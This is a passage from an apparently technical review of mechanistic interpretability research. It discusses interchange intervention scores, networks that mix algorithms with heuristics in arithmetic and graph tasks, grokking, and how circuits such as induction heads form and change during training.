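They also found one for an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. By editing two coordinates identified with the map, the researchers could change the tens digit as this algorithm predicts. But removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly seems to need these coordinates for addition, although backup mechanisms may have hidden part of the effect. With similar maps, the researchers could also use the carry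 information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

High IIA is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. A researcher who reports 0.82 should also report what the same kind of map scores on an untrained network and for an absurd algorithm, such as the gender rule. If those scores are close to 0.82, the result is weak evidence about the network. Ablating the proposed variable and testing on unfamiliar inputs provide further evidence.

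### When a continuous score only moves the threshold

Continuous scores are most useful when the inputs, the map and the baseline stay the same and only the network changes. If IIA rises from 0.60 at one checkpoint to 0.82 at the next, the network has probably changed in a way that a pass mark of 0.90 would hide. Researchers use similar scores to follow circuits through training.

Researchers often still apply a threshold to continuous scores at a later step, however. Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an η-approximate abstraction if its score passes a cutoff η, and Parekh sorts edges using a cutoff of 0.5 on their inclusion frequencies. Sun puts two subtasks in the same family if the correlation between their soft circuits is at least α. All 64 kinds of addition problem form one family at α = 0.4 and roughly five at 0.6. Every subtask becomes its own family as α approaches 1, and 80%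 of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Sun also found the same five groups by plotting the soft circuits without using α, which gives the groups some independent support, but the number of families still depends on α.

IIA also involves a threshold, because each swap either succeeds or fails. Suppose the predicted answer's logit is 0.1 below its rival's after every swap, so IIA is 0. If training raises the predicted answer's logit by 0.2, IIA jumps to 1, although the network has barely changed. The average logit difference moves only from −0.1 to +0.1, which gives a much better idea of the size of the change.

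## Can a network run parts of several algorithms at once?

An interchange intervention accuracy of 0.7 may mean that a network follows the proposed algorithm on some inputs and does something else on the rest. The network would then be running a mixture of algorithms, and finding the others would explain more than refining the proposed one. But a mixture can be hard to tell apart from a single algorithm that the researcher has described badly.

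### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for such a mixture in GPT-2 small. They trained the model further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, which makes 1,000 possible sums of the form X + Y + Z. They then considered five states that a layer might be in:

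- It holds X, Y and Z separately.
- It holds X + Y, with Z still separate.
- It holds Y + Z, with X still separate.
- It holds X + Z, with Y still separate.
- It holds only the total.

They tested each state by searching for the relevant quantity in each layer's activity and swapping it between inputs. Suppose the base input is 3 + 5 + 2 and the source input is 6 + 3 + 1. If a layer holds X + Y, swapping in the source's value of 9 should make the network answer 9 + 2 = 11.

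Researchers could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4 of GPT-2, but only their total by layer 11. The layers in between partly matched several states, with no sharp switch between them. The best match was the state in which X and Y had been added and Z was still separate, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has seen X but not Z when it processes Y.

The total matched perfectly in every layer, but an explanation that maps inputs to outputs in one step doesn't show how the network computes the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this one the trivial model.

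The partial matches in the middle layers may come from different stages of one algorithm rather than from several algorithms. A layer that holds X + Y and Z has done the first step of ordinary addition, and the network may reach that step in an earlier layer for some inputs than for others.

### Explaining more inputs or explaining them better

Pîslar and colleagues describe such a layer with a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several algorithms. In their example, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is 4 to 6, and computes the total directly if X is larger.

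They judge a combined model on two measures. Its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength is the share of inputs that it assigns to something other than the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

The two measures trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. Assigning every input to "add X and Y first" gives a strength of 1, but many swaps will fail.

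The researchers set a minimum faithfulness and look for the strongest combination that meets it. They test every pair of inputs in both directions and score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps worked, then add them to a group from the top down as long as the group's average score stays high enough. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat with the remaining algorithms. They assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

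Suppose that one algorithm perfectly explains 300 of the 1,000 sums and a second perfectly explains 200 of the others. At a faithfulness of 1, the first algorithm alone has a strength of 0.3, and the two together have a strength of 0.5. If the first algorithm has an accuracy of 0.8 across all the sums and the researcher accepts a faithfulness of 0.8, it has a strength of 1 by itself and the second algorithm adds nothing.

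The real results in layer 7 followed this pattern. Combinations explained more sums than the algorithms they combined did when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but this advantage disappeared at 0.8. A reader who saw only the results at 0.8 would conclude that one algorithm was enough.

In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a faithfulness of 1, no single algorithm explained more than about half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms explained 75% of them, and another explained 88%.

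Parts of the layer that have no effect could also produce the 75%, because swapping them succeeds whenever the answer should stay the same. If the part that supposedly holds X were idle, all 32 inputs in which X is true would still count as perfectly explained. A second idle part could account for half of the other 32 in the same way, which makes 48 of 64, or 75%. Only the 88% is higher than two idle parts could produce. The addition task is less open to this problem, because inputs that share a value of X, or of X + Y, make up at most a tenth of the total.

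The method also groups inputs by the results of their swaps and gives no rule for which inputs belong together. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would be better evidence of a mixture, because researchers could test it on swaps they had not used to find it.

### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

The weights themselves can also contain a mixture, with both parts acting on every input. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of each part in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks receive a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and must identify which pairs of nodes have a path between them.

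An exact algorithm for deciding whether two nodes are connected starts with the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and for each node paired with itself. Multiplying this matrix by itself finds all pairs within two steps of each other, and further multiplications find longer paths. A heuristic is to guess that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. This often works on random graphs, but it fails if the graph consists of two separate, densely connected groups.

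Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer in which each layer stores its output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream. They proved that each layer can triple the path length the network can handle, so *L* layers can handle paths of up to 3^*L* steps. An *L*-layer network of this kind with non-negative weights cannot handle every graph with longer paths.

They also proved that if the network treats all nodes alike, each block of its weights has the form

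block = *a*·I + *b*·J

where I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a matrix of ones. Every diagonal weight is therefore *a* + *b*, and every other weight is *b*. The I part combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, so it can trace paths. The J part adds up information from all nodes regardless of the edges between them, so it can count edges but can't trace a path. Ye and colleagues call these the algorithmic and heuristic channels.

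The weights of a one-layer network trained on random graphs with eight nodes came close to this form without being forced to. Both the algorithmic and heuristic channels grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the algorithmic share kept rising and the heuristic share fell, but the final network still contained both.

The heuristic survived because of the training data. If two connected nodes are too far apart for the network to trace the path, only the heuristic can give the right answer, so training strengthens it. Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because the heuristic wrongly predicts connections in them. When the researchers removed graphs with paths beyond the network's reach, the algorithmic share rose to nearly 100%. But removing too many graphs limited what the networks learned. Networks that could have handled three steps did not learn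 to do so when they were trained only on paths of up to two.

The networks could make perfect predictions without being purely algorithmic. When the training data included a few over-long graphs, they still predicted perfectly on unfamiliar graphs made of two separate chains, as long as the algorithmic share was above roughly 90%. This share measures the size of the weights, not how much each channel contributes to the answers, so 90% is not a general threshold for reliable predictions.

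An ordinary two-layer transformer behaved the same way. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but got almost none of the graphs made of two ten-node chains fully right. Two layers are enough for these chains, which need at most nine steps. When trained only on graphs with paths of up to nine steps, the transformer generalised to the chains. This suggests that it had also mixed an algorithm with a heuristic in the original training, although the exact division of the weights applies only to the simplified transformer.

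### Memorising and generalising in balance

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the amount of training data can determine which of two circuits a network uses. The paper studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and, much later, starts to answer unseen examples correctly.

Their explanation depends on weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. At some dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

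Varma and colleagues predicted that near this dataset size, training would produce either one circuit or a mixture. They trained 200 networks to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, using between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six networks ended with clearly middling accuracy on unseen examples, which the researchers called semi-grokking. One highlighted network reached 83%.

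Accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the two circuits, so that figure does not mean that the generalising circuit made up 83% of the network. The balance may also be temporary. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked ones would have done the same with more training. Their account also doesn't explain why grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. A stable mixture still seems possible, but it required a dataset size close to the balance point and appeared in few of the runs.

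### Two algorithms that may be one

In other cases, later research has made an apparent mixture look much more like a single method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add two numbers *a* and *b* and take the remainder after division by 59, much as a 12-hour clock shows 1 o'clock three hours after 10 o'clock. The networks often placed the numbers around circles, and Zhong and colleagues described two ways of using the circles.

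The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between them and checks which slice of the circle it falls in. For a circle with spacing *w*, they give the following logits to a possible answer *c*:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both formulas give their highest value when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza formula is near zero if *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. The network compensates by using several circles, with different pairs opposite each other on each. One pizza network scored 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three, so it was running several imperfect copies of the same algorithm at once.

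Zhong and colleagues used two continuous scores to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the output responds in the same way to small changes in the representations of *a* and *b*. Distance irrelevance is

(average standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same *a* − *b*) / (their standard deviation among all pairs)

It is low if the logit depends mainly on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts.

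| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pizza | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Typical clock | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with different amounts of attention, which can do the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. Most networks clearly used either the clock or the pizza algorithm, but some fell in between. The researchers suggested that these might be hybrids, with some circles used for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm.

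A partial match to an algorithm's formula is weak evidence that a network is a hybrid. "The Clock and the Pizza" isolated single circles in the pizza network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, while the clock formula still explained about 75%. The clock formula scored this high because the two formulas have similar shapes, not because three-quarters of the network was running the clock algorithm.

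Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the supposed clock networks also use the pizza algorithm. They examined Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and hundreds of new ones. In both types, the signals reaching a group of neurons formed a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. Neither of the 2023 scores always separated the types. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

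The score distributions still differ between the two types of network, and a few neurons in the networks with full attention contain a clock-like term. But these differences look more like variations on one design than a mixture of two algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared design as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons only narrows down the answer, but together the groups carry out a general algorithm. One group, for example, raises the scores of answers spaced about four apart. Other groups do the same with different spacings, and only the correct answer gets a strong boost from all of them.

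### Arithmetic by heuristics

In ordinary language models, the clues may not combine into anything so orderly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, including Llama3-8B. The models had to answer short problems, such as "226 − 68 =", without writing out any steps first.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, but many raise the logit of 158 a little. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

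They counted a neuron as an instance of a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 0.6 with those that the heuristic should cover. On this basis, they classified 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B. Two kinds of ablation then tested whether the classification mattered:

- **Removing one heuristic:** accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applied. It fell less on other problems.
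- **Removing the heuristics for one problem:** the model failed far more often than when the researchers removed the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that did not apply.

Problems that the model got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause its mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, but the difference is small and explains only part of why the model fails.

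Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics by looking for patterns that people recognise. They also note that these models treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools hard to use. Models that read single digits might work differently.

Later work adds evidence that models use heuristics but does not establish that heuristics are the whole mechanism. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that in three Llama 3 models, heuristic neurons usually keep their type whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, although less reliably for division. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compared several explanations of how models judge which of two quantities is larger. It cautions that its methods cannot rule out exact computation,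 which may coexist with heuristics in the same model.

### Are heuristics all there is?

Some researchers have proposed that everything a neural network does is a combination of heuristics. On this view, what looks like planning or reasoning comes from many simple rules, where rules in later layers use the results of rules in earlier layers. Partial mechanisms would then be normal, and a clean algorithm would be a pattern that people read into a large enough collection of rules.

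The main objection is that the claim is almost impossible to refute, because any computation can be divided into simple rules given enough of them. The claim would be testable if its supporters set limits, for example by saying that each rule depends on fewer than five others. Supporters reply that the useful part of the idea is that people will be able to understand the rules. But people may understand each rule without understanding the whole computation, just as they can understand a logic gate without understanding a processor made of billions of them.

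Another objection is that a set of heuristics may together form an algorithm. A neuron that favours every fourth number looks like a heuristic when studied alone, and some of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are of this kind. But in modular addition, groups of such neurons can add any two numbers correctly.

The strong claim therefore has too little content to be useful. The arithmetic and graph experiments give good support to a weaker claim, that language models often rely on rules that work only for a limited range of inputs.

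### Telling a blurred algorithm from a sum of heuristics

No finite set of correct answers can prove which rule a network has learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) makes this point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. An operation called "quus" is the same as addition if both numbers are below 57, but otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both rules.

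Researchers can still test particular rivals against each other, because a blurred algorithm and a sum of heuristics often lead to different predictions:

| Test | Blurred algorithm | Sum of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the two disagree | Mostly right answers | The heuristics' wrong answers |
| Numbers outside the trained range | Similar accuracy | Much lower accuracy |
| Longer inputs | Gradual decline, or failure at a known limit | Failure near the trained length |
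| Ablating one part | Damage wherever the algorithm needs that step | Damage mainly where that rule applies |

The most common test of whether a model has learned a rule is to give it longer inputs. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition are nearly perfect at the lengths they have seen, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers. Six kinds of remedy from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle but did not remove the collapse. The researchers argue that a system that had learned the rule should decline gradually, as its memory or precision runs out.

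However, a network can collapse suddenly without relying on heuristics. The simplified graph network can fail abruptly beyond 3^*L* steps even if it runs the exact algorithm, because it has no more layers to use. It therefore matters where the collapse happens. A two-layer network that fails on paths of ten steps may have reached its limit, but if it fails on the two-chain graphs, where nine steps are enough, a shortcut is a better explanation. On addition tasks, the way a model represents digit positions can also cause failures on longer numbers, so a collapse does not by itself show that the part that adds is at fault.

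Ablation damage that is limited to certain problems can also mislead researchers. Nikankin and colleagues found damage concentrated on the relevant problems, as expected if the network uses a bag of heuristics. But the pizza network also failed on particular pairs of numbers when researchers left it with only one circle, even though each circle was a copy of the same algorithm. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to check whether the remaining parts still follow a common formula, as the pizza network's circles do.

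The clearest evidence comes from inputs on which the competing methods give different answers. In a graph with two separate, densely connected groups, every node has many edges, so the heuristic predicts connections between the groups while the algorithm finds none. After standard training, Ye and colleagues' ordinary transformer was nearly perfect on random graphs but failed this test almost completely. For arithmetic in language models, nobody has yet described a rival algorithm precisely enough to design such a test, so there is good evidence that the models use heuristics, but whether they use only heuristics remains open.

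## Do circuits form gradually or all at once?

A network that mixes an algorithm with a shortcut may be partway through learning, as some of the semi-grokked networks may have been. Researchers can investigate this by comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In these comparisons, a behaviour often appears suddenly even though measurements of its parts increase steadily.

### The sudden rise of induction heads

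The best-known case for sudden formation comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability developed in one short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, when induction heads also appeared. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that the advantage at the 500th token was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so on a typical text the probability the model gave the later token rose from less than 1.2 times that of the earlier one to about 1.5 times.

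The window did not match any scheduled change in training settings, and it reappeared when the researchers trained some small models on different data. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could do what the previous-token head does. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that this experiment gives evidence about what caused the ability to develop, whereas ablating a finished model shows only what the ability depends on now.

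A circuit that forms suddenly relative to the whole training run can still grow gradually over many steps. The Pythia models, for example, process about 2.1 million tokens per training step, so a window of 2.5 billion tokens would last about 1,200 of their 143,000 steps.

Later work on small models found gradual growth of this kind. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why a model develops several induction heads and how they emerge. In Barez and colleagues' summary, many heads slowly became more induction-like, and their contributions were largely additive. The sharp change in the model's behaviour came from their combined effect, so it can't be traced to one head switching on at that moment.

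Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how the weights of a simplified transformer change during training. They proved that the weights move in at most 19 independent directions, and observed that only three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

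### A circuit that grows while accuracy stands still

The clearest evidence of hidden growth comes from grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon answered all of these correctly, but their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

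Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network does the task. Like the clock and pizza networks, it places the numbers around circles. A circle's frequency is the spacing of the numbers around it. The network they studied most closely relied on five key frequencies. Ablating these reduced performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

They then went back to earlier stages of training and computed two losses, where a loss measures how wrong the predictions are:

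- **Restricted loss:** the loss after ablating every frequency except the key ones. It falls as the key frequencies become able to solve the task without help.
- **Excluded loss:** the loss after ablating only the key frequencies. On the training examples, it is low while the network relies on memorised answers, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

Together with the ordinary losses, they divide training into three phases:

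| Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | Low | High | Falls | Rises |
| Cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Falls further | High |

The test loss doesn't seem to change while the circuit forms. On unfamiliar pairs, the memorising components still add large, unhelpful amounts to the logits. If the circuit raises the right answer's logit by 3 but the memorising components raise a wrong answer's by 8, the network gives the wrong answer even though the circuit is already there. During cleanup, weight decay removes most of the memorising components. Once they add less than 3, the network answers correctly, although the circuit may have changed very little.

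A progress measure is a quantity, such as the restricted loss, that changes continuously as a mechanism forms inside a network. These two measures do not depend on exactly how the network combines the numbers on each circle, so they should remain valid whether such networks use the clock or the pizza algorithm, a question disputed later. But they do depend on the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. They would treat a frequency that grew for a while and then faded as noise, so they can track a successful circuit but would miss one that started to form and failed.

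Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to language models, which are trained on far more data and rarely on the same example many times.

### How gradual parts produce sudden behaviour

Simple arithmetic explains part of the mismatch between parts and behaviour. Suppose that a circuit has *K* parts, that all of them must work for the answer to be right, and that each works on a share *p* of inputs, independently of the others. Then:

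success rate = *p*^*K*

With four parts, raising each one's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 6% to 66%.

| Reliability of each part | Success with four parts | Success with ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% |

If every part improves at a steady pace, a four-part circuit rarely succeeds in the first half of the process, and most of its improvement comes in the last third. With ten parts, the rise comes later and is steeper. How complete a partial circuit looks therefore depends on the measure. If each of the four parts works 70% of the time, the circuit is 70% complete by the average of its parts, but only 24% complete by how often it answers correctly.

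The formula assumes that the parts fail independently. If all four failed on the same half of the inputs, the circuit would succeed on 50% of all inputs, not 6%. Multiplication makes the curve steeper but doesn't turn it into a jump, so an abrupt change needs some other cause.

The choice of score can also make a change look more sudden. Accuracy on a question doesn't improve until the model ranks the right answer first, and some researchers have argued that sudden new abilities are an artefact of such scores. Barez and colleagues accept this for some reported cases but not all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures. In grokking, for example, the test loss stays high and then drops, much as the accuracy stays low and then rises.

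### Waiting for the last part

In this calculation, every part improves steadily. Dong (2026) proposes instead in *The Kinetics of Training* that the last missing parts of a circuit do not improve in stages. If training gives no reward until every part is in place, the network has to find all the missing parts in the same attempt.

Suppose that each of three missing parts has a 10% chance of falling into place at each attempt. If the network could keep each part as it found it, it would need about 18 attempts on average. If all three must come together at once, the chance per attempt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and the average wait is 1,000 attempts. Dong builds this into an equation for the rate at which circuits form:

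rate = *N* × *ν* × *σ* × e^(−*βK*) − *D*

*N* is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, *ν* is how often an attempt occurs during training, and *σ* is how strongly the data favour the circuit. *K* is the number of missing parts, *β* is the penalty for each one, and *D* is the rate at which training undoes partial progress. Each missing part therefore multiplies the expected wait by e^*β*.

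The equation's form comes from the physics of rare events, such as the first crystal forming in a cooling liquid. That theory applies only if the network explores enough between attempts to make each one nearly independent of the last. Dong calls this mixing and says it is unproved for transformers. A separate argument, based on theorems about how hard certain tasks are to learn, supports exponential growth in difficulty without assuming mixing, but only for tasks in which an incomplete set of parts gives no clue to the answer.

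Dong's first test used such a task. A small transformer had to report whether a particular set of *K* bits contained an odd number of ones. Someone who knows all but one of the bits can still only guess the answer. Dong taught networks some of the parts in advance and measured how long they took to learn the rest. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. The time therefore seems to depend on how many parts are missing and not on the size of the circuit. The medians are imprecise, though, and all three are compatible with any common value between about 1,300 and 8,000 steps.

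The task rules out partial credit by design, so it cannot show whether real circuits work this way. To test this, Dong ablated single heads in three Pythia models soon after various abilities had appeared. In the 32 cases that could distinguish the two theories, removing one of the circuit's heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left 100%. If the circuit's heads contributed equally, removing one should have left between 50% and 83%.

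This result is weaker than it looks, because Dong counted a head as a part only if the ability collapsed without it, and used only cases with at least two such heads. That selection made large drops likely. Dong also tested circuits that had already formed, and even if a circuit now needs all its parts, each part may have formed gradually. In the larger models, the pattern had disappeared by the end of training, when no single head was essential for copying.

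Dong's most useful result is a way to predict when an induction head will form. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so Dong scored both from 0 to 1 at each checkpoint and counted each as formed when its score first reached 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head did. If the previous-token head formed at step 800, for example, the induction head would be expected at about step 993. Dong then used the same ratio to predict when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models. The median error was 5%, and every prediction was within 25%. In OLMo 1B, which is from a different model family, the ratio was 1.244.

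Barez and colleagues complain that nearly all evidence for early-warning signs inside models is retrospective. Dong's forecast is a partial exception because the ratio was set before Dong measured the six models. It is only partial because the training runs were already complete, and five of the six models differ from the originals mainly in being trained on deduplicated data.

Any theory in which the induction head needs the previous-token head predicts that the induction head will form second, so the successful forecast does not establish this particular theory. The fitted value of *β*, which measures how much each missing part lengthens the wait, was only about 0.23 in the real models. Each missing part therefore multiplied the wait by about 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the task with no partial credit. Dong concludes that "real circuit formation is not a blind combinatorial search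 at all" and that most parts of a real circuit are useful by themselves and form early.

The regular timing of induction heads also suggests that they don't depend on a lucky last step. If a circuit's formation depends on a rare lucky event, the wait should vary between runs by about as much as its average. Dong found nearly this much variation in 60 runs on a hard artificial task, but the networks were solving it by a shortcut, which led Dong to withdraw a separate estimate of the cost per part. On easier tasks, the waits were almost identical. Induction heads, which form within about 5% of the predicted time, look more like the easier tasks. Some circuits may depend on a lucky last step, but there is little evidence that induction heads do.

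Other experiments by Dong show that a small change in the data can determine whether a circuit forms at all. When Dong continued the training of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction never formed in 12 runs in which repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less. At 28%, it formed in four runs out of five. Induction also failed to form when the model first trained on ordinary text for too long. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text, the model did not develop induction in 4,400 further steps on a mix that had worked earlier. The loss fell smoothly during the ordinary-text training, with no sign of a problem. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six attempts, which suggests that the heads had gradually specialized in other functions.

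### A jump that no analyst chose

A gradual process can also lead to a real jump. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The task was to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. This requires only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and the network must switch between them whenever it reads a 1.

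Training used every string of up to ten symbols. At first, the networks learned something like a branching tree with a separate state for each string, up to 2,047 states. The tree fits the training data perfectly but has no branch for an eleventh symbol. Later in training, states began to merge. Two strings can share a state if they always require the same answers, whatever follows them, and moving one string's state towards the other's is often the quickest way to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition.

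The states merged pair by pair, but the error on longer strings barely changed while the tree was growing and then dropped at the same time for every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. As long as some path still leads out of the known states, a long enough string will eventually follow it. Once enough states have merged that every path leads back to a known state, the network can process a string of any length.

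Here the task itself determines whether the algorithm is complete, because a set of states either covers every continuation or does not, regardless of an analyst's choice of threshold. The finished network still kept many more than two states, because some equivalent strings never came close enough to merge. Counting the unnecessary states would make the algorithm look unfinished, even though it works perfectly.

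The result may not extend to transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention patterns of a transformer trained on subtraction, but not in its hidden layer. Earlier research found that transformers do not fully generalise to longer strings on the odd-or-even task.

### Circuits that change after they form

A circuit may change after it forms. Xu followed Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints each, and again counted the induction heads that passed the selectivity limit of 50. Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text.

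| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at which three induction heads pass | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Share of training completed by then | 2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Tokens at which half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Overlap of early and final induction circuits | 33% | 33% | 29% |

Induction circuits formed within about the first 2% of training in all three models, while sinks took much longer to spread. The share of sinks rose steadily in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, it was 7% at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint, which Xu describes as a sharp transition. But those two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, nearly half the length of Pythia's training. Per token, the rise was no faster than the steepest stretches in the other two models, and it could have been gradual between the checkpoints.

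In both OLMo and OLMoE, the early and final induction circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads, but for different reasons. In OLMo, the early heads stayed and others joined them. In OLMoE, the two heads that were most selective when the circuit formed fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165.

Ablations suggest that some of these heads took on a different role in the circuit. In Pythia, removing the heads that later faded lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10 percentage points at formation but had no effect at the end, by which point they had turned into sinks. In OLMoE, removing the fading heads lowered accuracy by 10 points at formation and still by 4 points at the end. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which still carry out a step in induction. A score for one attention pattern therefore overstates how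 much of the mechanism has been replaced. The circuits contain only a few heads and each model was trained once, so the exact overlaps would probably differ in another run.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already asked whether a circuit's algorithm changes when its heads change. They studied Pythia models on several tasks, including the Mary and John task. In Pythia-160m, one head began to act as a Name Mover Head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

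The researchers checked the algorithm by testing its three links separately. They measured how much the answer depends on the heads that promote the right name or suppress the wrong one, how much those heads depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, and how much the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the heads that detect the repeated name. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have played the same role. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link to the answer. They stayed stable from the time the circuit formed to the end of training.

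This is good evidence that the same steps can continue while different heads carry them out. It is weaker evidence of how the algorithm formed, because Tigges and colleagues ran these tests only once every type of head was present. It is also compatible with large changes in how the heads divide the work. In Pythia-160m, He and colleagues saw the best single head lose most of its power to redirect the answer.

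### What does a formation date mean?

Dating a circuit to when its score reaches 0.5 is harmless if the score rises steeply, but if the score rises slowly, the date depends mostly on the threshold chosen. The invented circuits below both form at step 5,000 by Dong's rule.

| Circuit | Reaches 0.3 | Reaches 0.5 | Reaches 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Step 4,900 | Step 5,000 | Step 5,100 |
| Q | Step 2,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 8,000 |

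The date marks an event for P but only one moment in a long process for Q, and an analyst who used a threshold of 0.3 would say that Q formed much earlier than P. Dong tested the effect of such choices by repeating the forecast with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and two ways of estimating scores between checkpoints. The forecast worked with every choice, but its median error ranged from 4.4% to 13%.

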